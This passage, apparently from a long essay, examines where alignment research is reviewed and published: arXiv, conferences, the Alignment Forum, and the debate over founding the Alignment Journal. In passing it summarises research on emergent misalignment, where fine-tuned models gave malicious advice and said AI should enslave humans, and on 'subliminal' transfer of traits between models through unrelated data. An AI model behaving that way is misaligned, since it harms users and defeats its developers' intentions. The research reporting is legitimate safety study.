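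JMLR made its papers free to read and let authors keep the copyright. Its editors controlled the website. But it kept traditional peer review, and MIT Press printed a paper edition. The letter praised the old board of *Machine Learning* for representing all the main perspectives in the field, and did not accuse the journal of choosing the wrong papers. Because so many of the same people were involved, JMLR probably judged papers in much the same way as *Machine Learning* had.

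Robert Holte, the executive editor of *Machine Learning*, thought the letter was unfair. Stevan Harnad, a campaigner for free access to research, reproduced Holte's reply in *Constructive response and policy from Kluwer* (Harnad, 2001). Holte said that a third of the board had stayed and that there was enough good research for two journals. The publisher, Kluwer, already made papers free online between acceptance and printing, and let authors post them on their own websites at any time. Harnad argued that the right to post papers was all researchers needed and that founding rival journals was a waste of effort.

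Holte's reply weakens the case that only a new journal could have opened up access. But he also wrote that the main improvements had come in the previous 12 months, after JMLR had started. Competition may have pushed Kluwer to make them, although the internet was putting pressure on publishers anyway. Relying on authors to post their papers also meant that, once a paper appeared in print, a reader without a subscription could get it only if the author had done so.

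The resignations seem to have had a lasting influence on how the field publishes. In 2018 thousands of researchers pledged not to submit to a new machine learning publication from *Nature* because it would charge for access. *AI researchers boycott science journal* (AI News, 2018) reports that Tom Dietterich, one of the forty who had resigned, cited the events of 2001 in a statement against the new publication. There is no comparable sign that JMLR changed which problems researchers worked on.

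### Did these venues create an agenda or certify one?

None of the four cases shows that a venue created the research agenda of a whole field. That would require evidence that people took up questions because of the venue and would otherwise have worked on something else. Bell had proved his theorem and Clauser had tested it before *Epistemological Letters* existed. Distill's contributors already had their interests when they began writing for it, and JMLR took over a research community that already had a journal.

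The newsletter *Epistemological Letters* is the best example of a venue producing new questions. Bell's 1976 paper there started a debate about whether hidden variables could be related to the experimenters' choice of what to measure. His theorem assumes that they are not. Clauser, Bell and others argued about this in the newsletter over the next few years, and physicists and philosophers now regard their papers as classics. A conventional journal might have published the same arguments, but more slowly and perhaps only in finished form. The newsletter could host the debate without certifying anything. Some authors may have avoided citing it because of its informal status.

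The top five economics journals are the most likely to have steered their field, because tenure depends so heavily on publishing in them. Ambitious economists had good reason to work out what these journals would accept, so the editors did not need to propose a research agenda. This suggests that an editor's power to redirect research depends heavily on how much employers value the journal. Distill had a large readership but never had that kind of power.

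These cases may understate editors' influence. Historians tend to study ideas that eventually succeeded, such as Bell's theorem, which survived years of neglect. If a similar idea disappeared because its author couldn't publish it or find a job, we probably wouldn't know about it. The cases are therefore better evidence that good ideas can survive without a prestigious venue than of how often they do.

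A new alignment journal would probably have little effect at first on what researchers choose to study, however broad its scope, because few employers would give much credit for its papers. If employers came to rely on the journal, its selection rules would matter much more. For example, an editor's preference for experiments over theory could lead doctoral students to drop theoretical projects before writing anything to submit.

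## Where is alignment research judged now?

When the Alignment Journal opened, the field already had several ways of judging work but no single main venue. Researchers send alignment papers to machine learning conferences and general journals, publish them on company blogs, or upload them to arXiv, the server where most computer scientists post preprints. They also write for LessWrong, a public web forum, and for the Alignment Forum, a more selective site run by the same team. Many results appear in several of these venues.

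| Filter | Who decides | Main test | Time to a decision | What outsiders can see |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large conference | Area chairs, advised by reviewers | Soundness, novelty and importance | About 20 weeks | Acceptance, and at some conferences the reviews |
| Workshop | Its organisers | Fit with the theme, and promise | Weeks | Usually only acceptance |
| *Nature* | Staff editors, advised by reviewers | Soundness and broad importance | Months | Acceptance, and for some papers the reviewers' reports |
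| Company blog | The company | Rarely public | Up to the company | The post, with any code or data released |
| arXiv | Volunteer moderators | Subject and scholarly form | Usually days | That moderators let it through |
| Alignment Forum | Members and administrators | Interest to alignment researchers | Up to three days | A voting score and comments |
| LessWrong Review | Users, by vote | Lasting value | A year or more after posting | A ranking and signed reviews |

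The conference figure comes from the 2026 NeurIPS timetable.

### Conferences and workshops

Employers in machine learning recognise a conference paper more readily than any other credential. Most alignment papers compete for conference places with work from all of machine learning, but some organisers have set up separate tracks for alignment. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence ran a special track on alignment at its general AI conference in 2025 and 2026.

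NeurIPS has a track for position papers, which argue for a view instead of reporting new results. This suits some conceptual alignment work. In 2026 the track received nearly 970 submissions. NeurIPS announced that it would desk-reject 178 of them under its policy on the use of AI, and it asked for evidence of substantial human involvement in another 123. Together, these made up almost a third of the submissions.

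There seems to be no published acceptance rate for alignment papers at conferences, no count of how much alignment research goes through peer review, and no study of whose alignment work other researchers cite. ICLR's reviews are public, so someone could estimate an acceptance rate there by labelling the submissions about alignment. A low rate alone would not prove bias against the subject, though.

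Workshops are smaller meetings on one theme, usually held alongside a conference. They tend to welcome unfinished work and review it lightly. Most workshop papers do not count as archival publications, so authors can present an early result and submit the finished paper elsewhere. Hiring committees also give workshop papers less weight.

### *Nature* and the company blogs

In January 2026 *Nature* published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, which reports an alignment experiment that many researchers already knew about. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained language models to write insecure code, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to coding. For example, they gave malicious advice or asserted that AI should enslave humans. The team calls this emergent misalignment. It did not appear when the users in the training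 examples had deliberately asked for insecure code.

On 25 February 2025, nearly 11 months before the *Nature* article, the software developer Simon Willison quoted the abstract of an earlier paper on the same finding on his blog (Willison, 2025). Review may not account for the whole gap, because the article builds on the earlier paper and the authors may have spent some of the time on new work. But researchers who followed the subject could learn of the result without waiting for the *Nature* article.

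*Nature* added outside scrutiny and published the peer review file, which contains every reviewer's report and the authors' replies. Readers can see which doubts the reviewers raised and judge whether the authors answered them.

A second alignment paper appeared in *Nature* on 15 April 2026, after Anthropic had published the work on its Alignment Science Blog. The team had also posted it on LessWrong as *Subliminal Learning*, with links to the paper and code. The researchers, who came from Anthropic's fellowship programme and several other institutions, found in 2025 that one language model can pick up another's traits from data that seems unrelated to them. They trained a "student" model on number sequences written by a "teacher" model that preferred owls, and the student came to prefer owls too. According to Nature Asia, the researchers cautioned that the traits they had tested were simple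 and the mechanism was unclear.

Both *Nature* papers describe a surprising experiment that a biologist could follow without knowing the alignment literature. Two papers are too few to establish what the journal's editors prefer, but a general journal has an obvious reason to choose such results over a refinement of a theory that only specialists know.

A company can publish faster on its own blog than in a journal because nobody outside the company has to approve the post. Readers can check whatever methods, code and data the company releases, but they cannot see the results it decided not to release. Its blog could therefore give a flattering picture of its models even if every post were sound. Peer review would not solve this, because journals review only the studies they receive.

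### arXiv's rule on surveys and position papers

arXiv does not use peer review. Its moderators check that a submission fits the subject and has the form of a scholarly article, and most papers appear within days. On 31 October 2025 its computer science section announced stricter treatment of two types of paper. According to *Attention Authors* (2025), moderators will consider a position paper or a survey of existing research only after a journal or conference has peer-reviewed and accepted it. The Decoder reports that arXiv was responding to a flood of such papers, many of them generated with AI. Formally this was a change in how moderators apply existing rules, and it does not cover research papers about AI's effects on society.

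An alignment researcher with an experiment or a theorem can still post a preprint in arXiv's computer science section. Researchers who argue that a popular safety method will fail on more capable systems, or who survey the known objections to it, can no longer do so while they wait for reviewers. On a timetable like that of NeurIPS, this delays the preprint by about 20 weeks, and by more if the first conference rejects the paper.

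Short conceptual papers already had trouble in arXiv's computer science section. *Moderating principles* (2022), a blog post about selection there, concludes that papers of two or three pages that sketch an idea without substantive results do not qualify as scholarly articles, even if the idea is new and a workshop has published the paper.

Authors can post these papers elsewhere. Stanford researchers can deposit preprints in the Stanford Digital Repository and immediately receive a DOI, a permanent identifier that makes a paper easy to cite. Independent researchers can use an open repository such as Zenodo, or a forum. Fewer computer scientists will probably see a paper in any of these places.

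arXiv has also become stricter with authors of every kind of paper. CERN Courier (2026) reports that anyone who submits unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that do not exist, risks a year's suspension.

### Membership and promotion on the Alignment Forum

The Alignment Forum is more open to unfinished and conceptual work. LessWrong's team launched it in 2018 because they believed a forum with immediate publication and public voting would serve a young field better than a journal or conference. The rules below come from its 2021 user guide, *Welcome & FAQ!*, so the numbers may have changed.

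At that time the Forum had about 50 to 100 members, who could post and comment without review. Any member could also promote a post or comment from LessWrong to the Forum. Everything on the Forum also appears on LessWrong. As a rule of thumb, a contribution is suitable if its author would raise it at a research workshop or with a colleague in the lab.

The Alignment Forum's administrators are likely to invite people to become members only after their work has excited several existing members. Doing alignment research for a living is not enough. In *How does one get invited to the alignment forum*, an administrator says more loosely that the usual routes are writing LessWrong comments that members promote, attending certain events, or already being known to the administrator for good alignment work. The last route favours people with a reputation, much as single-blind review does. An independent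 board, including representatives of the main alignment organisations, oversees major decisions.

Since August 2021, non-members have also been able to submit posts directly to the AI Alignment Forum. The administrators promise to decide within three days and to explain any rejection in at least one sentence. The post appears on LessWrong immediately and stays there even if they reject it. The Forum's policy is to tolerate some wrongful rejections so that researchers can trust what they find there. A wrongful rejection harms authors less than one from a journal would, because people can still read the post on LessWrong.

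Readers vote posts up or down, which gives each post a score called karma. The Forum keeps its own karma, separate from LessWrong's. The scores are quick and public, but voters do not have to give reasons, so a reader cannot tell whether they checked the argument or just liked the conclusion. Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes about the future of AI, once recommended reviewing the highest-karma posts first, because flaws matter more in posts that people like.

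### Is the Forum more closed than a journal?

In 2021 a doctoral student who worked on interpretability publicly complained about the Alignment Forum's membership process in *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*. The student had applied three times without an answer. A co-author who was already a member posted their literature review on the Forum and had to handle the corrections and comments because the student could not reply. About six months after first applying, the student learned through the co-author that the main way to become a member was to post on LessWrong and wait for an invitation. The student worried that other AI researchers would see the Forum as a closed club, and that academics would not want their work to appear only on LessWrong, which they associated with a different community.

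A Forum administrator apologised and promised to fix the fault that stopped co-authors from replying. The administrator defended restricted membership, however, arguing that members choose what others will read, so the administrators must trust their judgement. The application form only collected information for future rounds of invitations. Almost all the researchers consulted before launch had said they would not take part in an open forum, because they expected poor discussion. The administrator also argued that most academic discussion takes place in private, whereas anyone can read the Forum and comment through LessWrong.

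The student replied that they were using "closed" in different senses. Anyone can submit a paper to a conference and join the discussion there if it is accepted. The student had found it easier to get a safety paper into an AI conference than a post onto the Forum. Non-members needed a way to ask for a decision and learn the reasons for it, though the student conceded that this might turn into peer review.

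The administrator had the better argument about reading and commenting, since anyone can publish on LessWrong and get responses the same day, which no journal offers. The student was right about selection, because an outsider then had no formal way to ask the Forum to consider a post. By August 2021 the Forum had introduced direct submissions, which fixed much of this. Immediate publication on LessWrong also avoids one of the administrator's objections to a submission queue, that authors would get no responses while they waited. A rejected author may still get only one sentence of explanation, whereas a journal would usually send the reviewers' reports.

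### Attempts to add detailed reviews

In February 2021 three alignment researchers, Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, started an unofficial project to review Alignment Forum posts in depth. They hoped to learn enough to write guidelines for an official process. In *Suggestions of posts on the AF to review*, Shimi (2021) asked users which posts to choose. John Wentworth, a frequent contributor, wanted a tough review that authors could request once they were confident in an idea, because much of the Forum's work is exploratory and needs gentler review at first. Collman worried that reviewing research agendas might push people towards agendas that were easy to justify.

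The first review covered a post by Kokotajlo about how soon AI might transform society. Kokotajlo argued that if the AI developers of 2020 had a trillion times more computing power, their existing methods would very probably be enough to build such AI. Writing for the three reviewers in *Review of “Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute”*, Shimi said that the post mattered only if so much computing power could arrive soon, and that Kokotajlo had not defended this assumption.

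Kokotajlo replied in the discussion below the review that he neither made the assumption nor believed it. He argued that if a trillionfold increase would very probably be enough, people should also become more confident that a much smaller one, such as a millionfold increase, would be. One reviewer admitted misreading a key sentence, but still objected that people might learn little about a millionfold increase from scenarios built around a trillionfold one.

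A participant explained the objection with a game of two coin tosses. The player scores 1 point if the first toss is heads, 2 if only the second is, and 3 if neither is, so the chances are 50%, 25% and 25%. Suppose the player learns that the second toss was heads. A score of 3 is now impossible, but the chance of scoring 1 is still 50%, so the chance of scoring 2 rises from 25% to 50%. In the same way, evidence that a trillionfold increase would be enough might not raise the chance that a millionfold increase would be enough.

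The reviewers examined the post closely but still misunderstood its premise. In a confidential process, an editor might have rejected the post because of their misunderstanding. Here the author could correct the reviewers in public, and the discussion moved on to a better objection than the one in the review.

Perret wrote the second review, of a research agenda by Abram Demski about teaching AI systems to follow norms when they cannot fully trust any human feedback. The reviewers objected to Demski's main example, learning a language, because language has no single ideal of correct use. They also noted that the post did not argue that its requirements were critical for safety. They did not hold the lack of solutions against Demski, because an agenda is meant to set out open problems. Reviewers can evidently find weak examples and missing arguments in conceptual work, even without agreed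 standards for judging its importance.

LessWrong runs a more regular process, the yearly LessWrong Review. Users nominate posts from an earlier year, hold a preliminary vote, write public reviews, and vote again on which posts have lasting value. Reviews are harder to get than nominations. Halfway through the second annual Review, users had nominated 121 posts but written only 51 reviews, according to *We're half way through the second annual review*. They had written 118 reviews the year before.

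In *Review AI Alignment posts*, an organiser of the review of posts from 2021 urged alignment researchers to take part, as a test of how the field might review its work. Users had nominated 88 alignment posts. The organiser had hesitated to create anything more official because the field had so few shared standards of quality.

Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind, thought that a lot of alignment work was confused or stated points without arguing for them, but did not expect reviewers to do better than the authors. Shah predicted that reviewers would repeat old disagreements about whether the work was worth doing instead of examining its details. Shah added that commenters on the two forums typically did not know enough machine learning to judge the details of a machine learning paper.

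Another participant pointed out that reviewers do not have to be better than authors if the two groups make different mistakes. Suppose an author finds eight of the ten errors in a draft, and a weaker reviewer would find only half of the ten. If the two tend to miss different things, the reviewer will find about one of the remaining two errors. Shah accepted the point but still expected reviewers to miss the problems.

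Shah valued detailed reviews because it is easier to decide how much to trust evidence that someone else has checked. But Shah already gave authors feedback in private, and estimated that public reviews would take perhaps ten times as much work, since they would have to make sense to readers with very different backgrounds. Another participant suggested checking details soon after publication and assessing a work's importance about two years later. The LessWrong Review comes too late for the early check. No one seems to have measured how good its reviews are, so Shah's prediction remains untested.

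### Is theoretical and conceptual work the worst served?

Some alignment researchers believe that existing venues serve theoretical and conceptual work worst. Their claim is more convincing for conceptual work than for mathematical theory. Conferences publish theorems and arXiv accepts them, so a theorist's main difficulty is finding reviewers who can both check the proof and understand why the result matters. A purely conceptual paper has fewer options, because arXiv's computer science section may refuse it until another venue accepts it, and at a conference it may fit only a position paper track.

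The Alignment Forum's early users, by contrast, were keen on both. In a survey of 34 of them, theoretical alignment research received the highest average interest, 4.4 on a five-point scale. Machine learning research on alignment scored 4.2, and informal discussion of research methods and assumptions scored 4.1. The respondents had chosen to join the Forum, so their interests may not match the field's. If Shah is right about the commenters, experimental papers may get too little expert scrutiny there.

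Conceptual work therefore seems to lack certification more than readers. Someone who writes an influential Forum post may be well known among alignment researchers and still have little to show a university hiring committee, whereas an experimentalist can post a result on the Forum and also publish it at a conference. There is too little evidence to say whether mathematical theory has the same problem, because nobody has compared acceptance rates for different kinds of alignment work. Such a comparison would also leave out theorists who never submit because they expect reviewers not to understand their work.

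## Should alignment research have its own journal?

Alignment researchers debated founding a journal for about eight years before one opened. In 2018 Gordon Worley asked LessWrong's readers about starting one in a short post, *Idea: Open Access AI Safety Journal*, but nothing came of the proposal. He wrote that a journal could make the field more visible, recruit reviewers who work in it, and give researchers a respectable place to publish rigorous ideas far outside the mainstream. But he also wrote that preprints might be good enough, that readers can often judge a paper by reading it, and that reviewing takes time from research.

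Adam Shimi reopened the question in January 2021 with *The Case for a Journal of AI Alignment*, a few weeks before he started the project to review Alignment Forum posts. He proposed a journal with one editor from each large alignment group and perhaps some independent researchers. Each paper would have at least one reviewer from a different part of the field. Authors would explain how their work helps to align AI and describe its information hazards, the harms that could follow if the knowledge spread. The journal would name its reviewers and publish their reports. Several established researchers replied that the idea was premature or unnecessary.

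Jess Riedel and Dan MacKinlay announced the Alignment Journal early in 2026. In *The Alignment Journal*, MacKinlay, Murfet and colleagues (2026) announced that it was open for submissions on 22 October and explained how they thought it would help. The founders have said they will continue only if researchers' feedback is positive and the editors still think the journal achieves something that would not happen without it.

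### Better criticism for authors

Shimi thought that alignment researchers rarely get expert criticism. Conference reviewers tend to judge a paper's short-term relevance to machine learning, and posts on the Alignment Forum seldom attract deep comments. The only thorough review Shimi knew of took place in private Google documents. Such reviews help well-connected authors, but readers without access to the documents can't tell how closely anyone has checked the work.

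David Manheim doubted that a journal would give better feedback. He had published in specialist journals such as *Health Security*, and in his experience informal feedback on AI safety ideas was at least as good as their reviews. Another participant, who had published several physics papers, recalled only one useful reviewer comment, which pointed out a typo in an equation. A third argued that reviewers mainly control quality, whereas the most valuable comments suggest combining one idea with another and usually come up in conversation.

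Others had better experiences. Worley found that reviewers of mathematics papers pointed out related work that none of the authors' colleagues knew about. The participant with the physics papers also came to view peer review more favourably, partly because a direct request to review a paper might motivate more effort than an open invitation to comment.

That is a good reason to ask specific people for reviews, but it doesn't require a journal. In the same discussion, Shimi suggested a simpler scheme in which Alignment Forum users would earn a token for each review they wrote and spend it on a review of their own work. Rohin Shah, who saw little benefit in a journal, was willing to try this.

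The argument about feedback depends on whether reviewers recruited by a specialist journal write more useful comments than conference reviewers or colleagues do. The participants relied only on their own experience, and nobody seems to have tested the claim in alignment. An editor could test it by getting reports on the same papers from all three groups and asking the authors to rate the reports without knowing which group wrote each one.

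Evidence from elsewhere shows that review can improve work in favourable conditions. Simply Statistics' *Preprints are great, but post publication peer review isn’t ready* (2016) mentions an experiment, which it admits was contrived, where accuracy rose from 39% to 78% after reviewers looked at the solutions. But accuracy is much harder to define for a paper that proposes a new way of thinking about deceptive AI systems than for a problem with a known answer.

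### Who bears the cost of reviewing?

The main economic argument for the new journal is that researchers do too little reviewing. The Alignment Journal's first announcement calls peer review a public good, meaning that people benefit from it whether or not they contribute. Because most of the benefit of a review goes to other researchers (a positive externality), individual researchers have too little reason to review, even when the benefit to the field would justify the work.

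Suppose a careful review takes ten hours, and what the reviewer learns from the paper is worth four hours of their time. The review also saves 50 readers half an hour each by helping them decide whether to read the paper. The field gains 25 + 4 − 10 = 19 hours, but the reviewer loses six and may refuse. Payment or public credit that the reviewer values at more than six hours would solve this problem. But if only eight readers benefit, they save four hours in total and the field loses two, so paying the reviewer would encourage a review that wasn't worth doing.

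These figures are invented, but they show that the argument holds only if enough readers use the results of each review. Readers may save little time if they learn only that a paper was accepted, and not what it is good for. This is partly why the founders plan to publish a review summary with every accepted paper. Nobody has measured how much time such summaries save alignment researchers.

Worley had listed the drain on researchers' time as one reason against a journal. Shimi replied that reviewing is an essential part of belonging to a research community, takes far less time than mentoring newcomers, and introduces reviewers to new ideas and collaborators. Shimi thought the burden was reasonable as long as nobody had too many papers to review.

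Whether the reviewing load of an alignment journal is reasonable depends on how widely editors can spread it. If the journal sends 200 papers a year to two reviewers each, and each review takes ten hours, reviewing takes 4,000 hours a year, roughly the working time of two full-time researchers. Spread across 500 researchers, that would be 0.4% of their working time. But if only 20 people could judge most of the papers, each would have to spend about a tenth of their working year reviewing.

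The founders think researchers should probably spend between 0% and 25% of their working hours on reviewing. They consider about $3,000 per paper a sensible amount to pay reviewers, and they estimate that a typical paper costs $50,000 to $200,000 to produce in the United States. At those figures, reviewing would add 1.5% to 6% to the cost of a paper. Paying reviewers can lead experts to review instead of doing other work, but it can't increase the number of experts in the short run.

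Journals in other fields also struggle to find reviewers. In *Screening, sorting, and the feedback cycles that imperil peer review*, Bergstrom and Gross (2025) warn that the shortage of willing and qualified reviewers may threaten peer review. On the day the Alignment Journal opened, it listed four papers under review, with three of nine reviewer places filled. These figures cover only one day, so they are weak evidence of whether the journal will find enough reviewers. Turnaround times over its first year should be much better evidence.

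### What a certificate is worth to outsiders

The Alignment Journal's founders want its certification to help funders and researchers in neighbouring fields recognise the best results. They also say that people who explain AI risks to the public prefer peer-reviewed research, so workshop papers are of limited use to them.

Certification by a journal would help outsiders only if they trusted the journal and its decisions deserved that trust. Neither condition has been tested yet. The disagreements between the NeurIPS committees suggest that a single acceptance should carry only moderate weight. Readers who can't judge the research themselves have the most to gain from certification, but they are also the least able to notice poor editorial decisions. A funder with alignment researchers on its staff needs certification less, because those researchers can assess the paper themselves.

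Ryan Carey, another alignment researcher, agreed in 2021 that the main purpose of a journal is to certify quality, which helps a field grow and helps its researchers' careers. But Carey argued that certification works only if the venue is prestigious. Publication in NeurIPS or the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* made other researchers take AI safety more seriously, but publication in little-known journals did not. A new alignment journal would probably start with no more prestige than one of these.

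Shah cited the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, which had published some safety work, as a warning. Shah had heard safety researchers say things like "oh, that was published at AGI, it's probably not worth reading". Others recommended it only for papers that could not get into a "real conference". Someone replying to Worley's proposal had raised a related danger, that AI researchers might see safety as a fringe field with its own fringe journal and become more reluctant to work on it.

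A new journal can get stuck with a low reputation even if every researcher would like it to succeed. Suppose a strong paper adds 10 points to its author's career if it appears at NeurIPS and 4 if it appears in the new journal. Twenty strong papers might raise the journal's value to 10 for everyone who publishes there afterwards, but their authors would each give up 6 points, and later authors would get most of the benefit. Each author therefore has a reason to send strong work to NeurIPS and weaker work to the journal, which keeps its reputation low.

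The Sooty Empiric's *Journal Prestige Advice for Graduate Students* (2026) describes the same effect in philosophy, where people send what they consider their best work to the best journals, which helps sustain those journals' reputations. Awards or a famous editorial board might persuade early contributors to risk submitting to a new journal.

Some new journals have overcome this problem. The *Journal of Machine Learning Research* did so with the help of editors who had left the field's leading journal. A commenter on *An Alignment Journal*, the announcement of the new alignment journal, pointed to *Quantum*, a physics journal about ten years old that runs on volunteer work and modest fees and still attracts papers of reasonable quality.

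*Nature* is an older example. Reason's *How Nature Became a 'Prestige' Journal* attributes its survival to a rich publisher's patronage, well-connected scientists and fast publication, as well as to scientific merit. *The Reader* and *Scientific Opinion*, founded a few years earlier, both folded. The Alignment Journal has similar advantages: philanthropic funding, some eminent advisers and a plan to publish quickly. But historians can always find advantages in a journal that survived, and the journals that failed may have had some of the same ones.

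A new alignment journal would therefore probably have low prestige at first, which may or may not last. Shah's example covers only one journal and rests on a few remarks from colleagues, but it does show that a journal can exist for years and publication in it can still be weak evidence of a paper's quality.

### Was 2021 too early?

Carey objected to the timing of a journal more than to the idea. In 2021 Carey thought that conferences were quickly becoming more open to safety research. Some had added safety to the subjects authors and reviewers could choose. Ten or so safety papers had appeared in leading AI venues in the previous year, and Carey expected their authors to become reviewers the next time. Work such as *Logical Induction*, a mathematical theory of reasoning under uncertainty about mathematics, remained very hard to publish, but Carey thought belonging to a prestigious field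 was worth that drawback.

Carey expected the balance to change within one and a half to three years. When asked for specifics, Carey gave four conditions and said most of them should hold before anyone started a journal.

| Carey's condition | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| The field publishes 3 to 10 times as many papers a year as causal inference, a branch of statistics, did in 2021 | Unclear, because the count depends on what qualifies as alignment |
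| About three tenured professors at top-ten universities who are strongly committed to alignment, and three more sympathetic ones with around 10,000 citations, want to be editors | Partly met, since the senior editors include professors at Stanford and University College London and an associate professor at MIT |
| More than 20 excellent papers a year cannot get into other leading AI journals (Carey guessed about two in 2021) | Unknown |
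| There is more than a 20% chance that another group will start a similar but worse journal within three years | A matter of judgement |

The third condition matters most, because a journal that fills a gap still needs enough good papers to publish. Conferences have continued to open up to alignment research. Language Log's *Alignment* reproduces the 2026 call for papers from the alignment track of a general AI conference, which invited work on human values, oversight, interpretability, governance and even superintelligence. The Alignment Journal's founders still say that machine learning conferences favour short-term gains in capability over long-term understanding. They may be right, but a list of good papers that conferences had rejected would be more convincing.

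Timing also matters because a failed attempt could make a later one less likely to succeed. When Worley suggested that even a 10% chance of success might justify trying, a critic replied that researchers would be less enthusiastic about a second journal after the first had collapsed. Suppose a half-hearted attempt has a 10% chance of success and a full effort has a 30% chance, but an earlier failure halves the latter to 15%. Someone who makes the half-hearted attempt first, and the full effort only if that fails, will succeed with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.15, or 23.5%, which is lower than the 30% chance from starting with the full effort.

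Nobody knows how large this effect is, because alignment has had no failed journal to learn from. The new journal has paid staff, purpose-built software and a year of secured funding, so it looks more like a full effort than a cheap one.

### Careers and newcomers from other fields

The two sides agreed about careers more than they seemed to. Manheim warned that narrow journals count for little in academic rankings, so publishing in one could make it harder for a safety researcher to have a mainstream career. Shimi replied that computer science departments hire mostly on conference papers, and that authors could present work at a conference first and publish an extended version in the journal. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had shared Manheim's concern, found this largely reassuring.

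If computer science hiring committees hardly look at journals, an alignment journal won't help a computer scientist's career much. It should help more in disciplines such as philosophy and mathematics, where researchers normally publish in journals. The Sooty Empiric doubts that journals are good guides to quality, but warns philosophy students that employers may think less of someone who never tries to publish through peer review. A philosopher who writes only on the Alignment Forum could face that problem.

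The founders hope to attract such people by recruiting reviewers from neighbouring fields and by offering the permanent identifiers and formal publication record that universities expect. An early reader thought the announcement's language assumed LessWrong's worldview and might make other academics feel that it was not addressed to them. One founder agreed and promised more conventional wording.

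Manheim feared that a separate journal would instead isolate safety researchers further from the rest of AI. Both predictions are about who will write for the journal and who will read it. Neither has been tested, but the first two or three years of papers should test them. If few authors come from outside the existing alignment community, and few papers elsewhere in AI cite the journal, Manheim will have been right.

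Another objection in the 2021 discussion was that a journal would drive away the researchers already working on a subject by making it prestigious. Researchers who worry about catastrophic AI risks often choose subjects because mainstream academics neglect them for lack of prestige. Once a journal made a subject respectable, academics would take it up, and the original researchers and their funders would move elsewhere. This may well describe how some people choose projects, but it is a weak reason not to have a journal, because getting more academics to work on a neglected safety problem would be a success.

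### Delay, and a record that readers can find

Manheim also complained that journal articles are often a year or more out of date when they appear, while preprints and conferences let researchers build on each other's work faster. PLOS ONE's turnaround times show that the delays are real. The founders aim to publish papers about a month after submission, an ambitious target that they do not expect to reach at first.

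A slow journal delays reading only if authors keep their papers private during review. Machine learning researchers normally post preprints, as Shimi pointed out, and have often read a paper long before its conference. They still have to wait to learn whether it passed peer review. Position papers and surveys are the exception, because arXiv requires them to be accepted elsewhere first. A journal that decided quickly could get them onto arXiv sooner than a conference would.

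A journal might also make research easier to find. Shimi thought most people kept up by following particular researchers and the Alignment Forum, so they could miss whole approaches, including much of the work done at universities. A journal with varied contents would be a good place to send someone who wanted an overview. Manheim replied that textbooks and non-technical introductions do this better, and Kokotajlo proposed a textbook, an encyclopedia or a collection of existing papers. Authors whose work went into one of these could still publish it elsewhere.

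Shimi thought alignment was not ready for a textbook, because its research directions had different foundations and few results were settled. Another participant answered that psychology textbooks routinely present three incompatible theories, with good evidence for each, before moving on to the next topic. Kokotajlo added that trying to write a textbook would help researchers gain the perspective they lacked.

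Kokotajlo had the better case on overviews. A journal contains only papers that authors submit and editors accept, and archival rules generally exclude work published elsewhere. The Alignment Journal considers a conference paper only if its authors have substantially extended it. The journal can therefore provide a permanent, searchable record of its own papers, but not of the whole field. Worley had already noted that a regularly published list of reviewed preprints and articles might provide most of the benefit, and such a list could include papers from every venue.

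Another venue can also divide readers' attention by giving them one more place to check. An overlay journal, which reviews papers hosted on a preprint server instead of hosting its own, reduces this problem a little because the papers stay where people already look. Both Manheim and a participant in the 2018 discussion preferred that design. A survey of how alignment researchers find papers, conducted before and after the launch, could help show whether a journal saves readers time or takes more of it.

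Shimi's critics raised fewer worries about dangerous information than Shimi had anticipated in the proposal. Shimi thought a paywall would not keep a harmful paper from determined readers, so authors worried about a result should not publish it anywhere. But Shimi conceded that listing a paper in an official-sounding journal could attract people with bad intentions.

### Would popularity choose the papers instead?

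Some critics would object to a new journal in any field. The psychologist Adam Mastroianni argued in a widely read essay that science should stop relying on peer review before publication. His follow-up in Experimental History, *The dance of the naked emperors*, summarises his argument that universal review before publication is recent and historically unusual, that it does not seem to achieve what its supporters claim, and that other methods are worth trying. He describes this as an argument against monoculture and asks why every scientist should have to publish in the same way. He has also released research by simply putting a paper online.

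The historical claim is sound, as the Royal Society and *Nature* illustrate. The second claim is partly right, because reviewers are unreliable, though they do better than chance. The third does not count against an alignment journal, because alignment researchers already publish in many ways and nobody has to use the journal. If monoculture is the problem, an optional journal with unusual procedures may even help.

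In *Yes, peer review sucks. But attention-economy hellscapes would be worse*, the sociologist Robert de Vries (2023) accepts much of Mastroianni's criticism but asks how anyone would find good papers without journals. De Vries's first academic paper took more than a year and two rounds of revision to publish, then gathered a steady trickle of citations. De Vries had no website and did not use social media, so almost nobody would have seen the paper if it had only been online. De Vries argues that without journals, authors who are good at attracting attention would get read, whether or not they were good scientists.

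De Vries proposes replacing today's journals with small online forums, each devoted to one topic, with public ratings and comments. A forum would send every new paper to randomly chosen members, who would have to review a few papers every few months to keep the right to post. Random assignment matters because voluntary reviewers tend to choose papers that are already popular.

Simply Statistics reached a similar conclusion in 2016. It argued that prestigious journals are biased towards famous authors, but that an unknown author can still get in. If nobody curated papers, it said, what people read would depend on popularity and Twitter followers. The experiment with Vernon Smith's name suggests that the bias towards famous authors is serious.

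The Alignment Journal's founders say that trends and hype misdirect attention on preprint servers and forums, and that expert readers examine only the most popular work in depth. A careful paper on an unfashionable problem may get no serious reader there, but a journal editor can ask two people to read it. This is a strong argument for assigning reviewers, provided that the editor doesn't follow the same fashions. If editors relied heavily on volunteers who choose papers from a public list, popular papers would again find reviewers first.

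Readers in small fields may also need less help choosing what to read. Herzog (2026), in *Academic publishing as a public good*, speculates that this choice is easier where researchers know each other and the field has clear boundaries. Alignment was small when Worley and Shimi made their proposals, but its boundaries have never been clear, since relevant work may come from economics, philosophy or statistics. Readers have probably come to need a filter more as the field has grown.

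Nobody seems to have tested whether journals spread attention more fairly than forums do in alignment. Researchers could test this by choosing papers by well-known and unknown authors that independent experts rated equally good, then counting how many people read each group's papers carefully in each venue. Without such a test, the claim that the Forum overlooks careful, unpopular work is plausible but unproven.

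### Narrowing the field and chasing status

Shimi imagined a journal varied enough not to favour any one approach, but the founders of the Alignment Journal chose a narrower focus. In their announcement, they gave priority to conceptual and theoretical work because they thought conferences served it poorly. In the discussion below the announcement, one founder said the journal did not yet plan to publish replications of experiments, partly to keep its message clear at the start. According to its later statement of scope, the journal is unlikely for now to review work on governance or on how people interact with AI.

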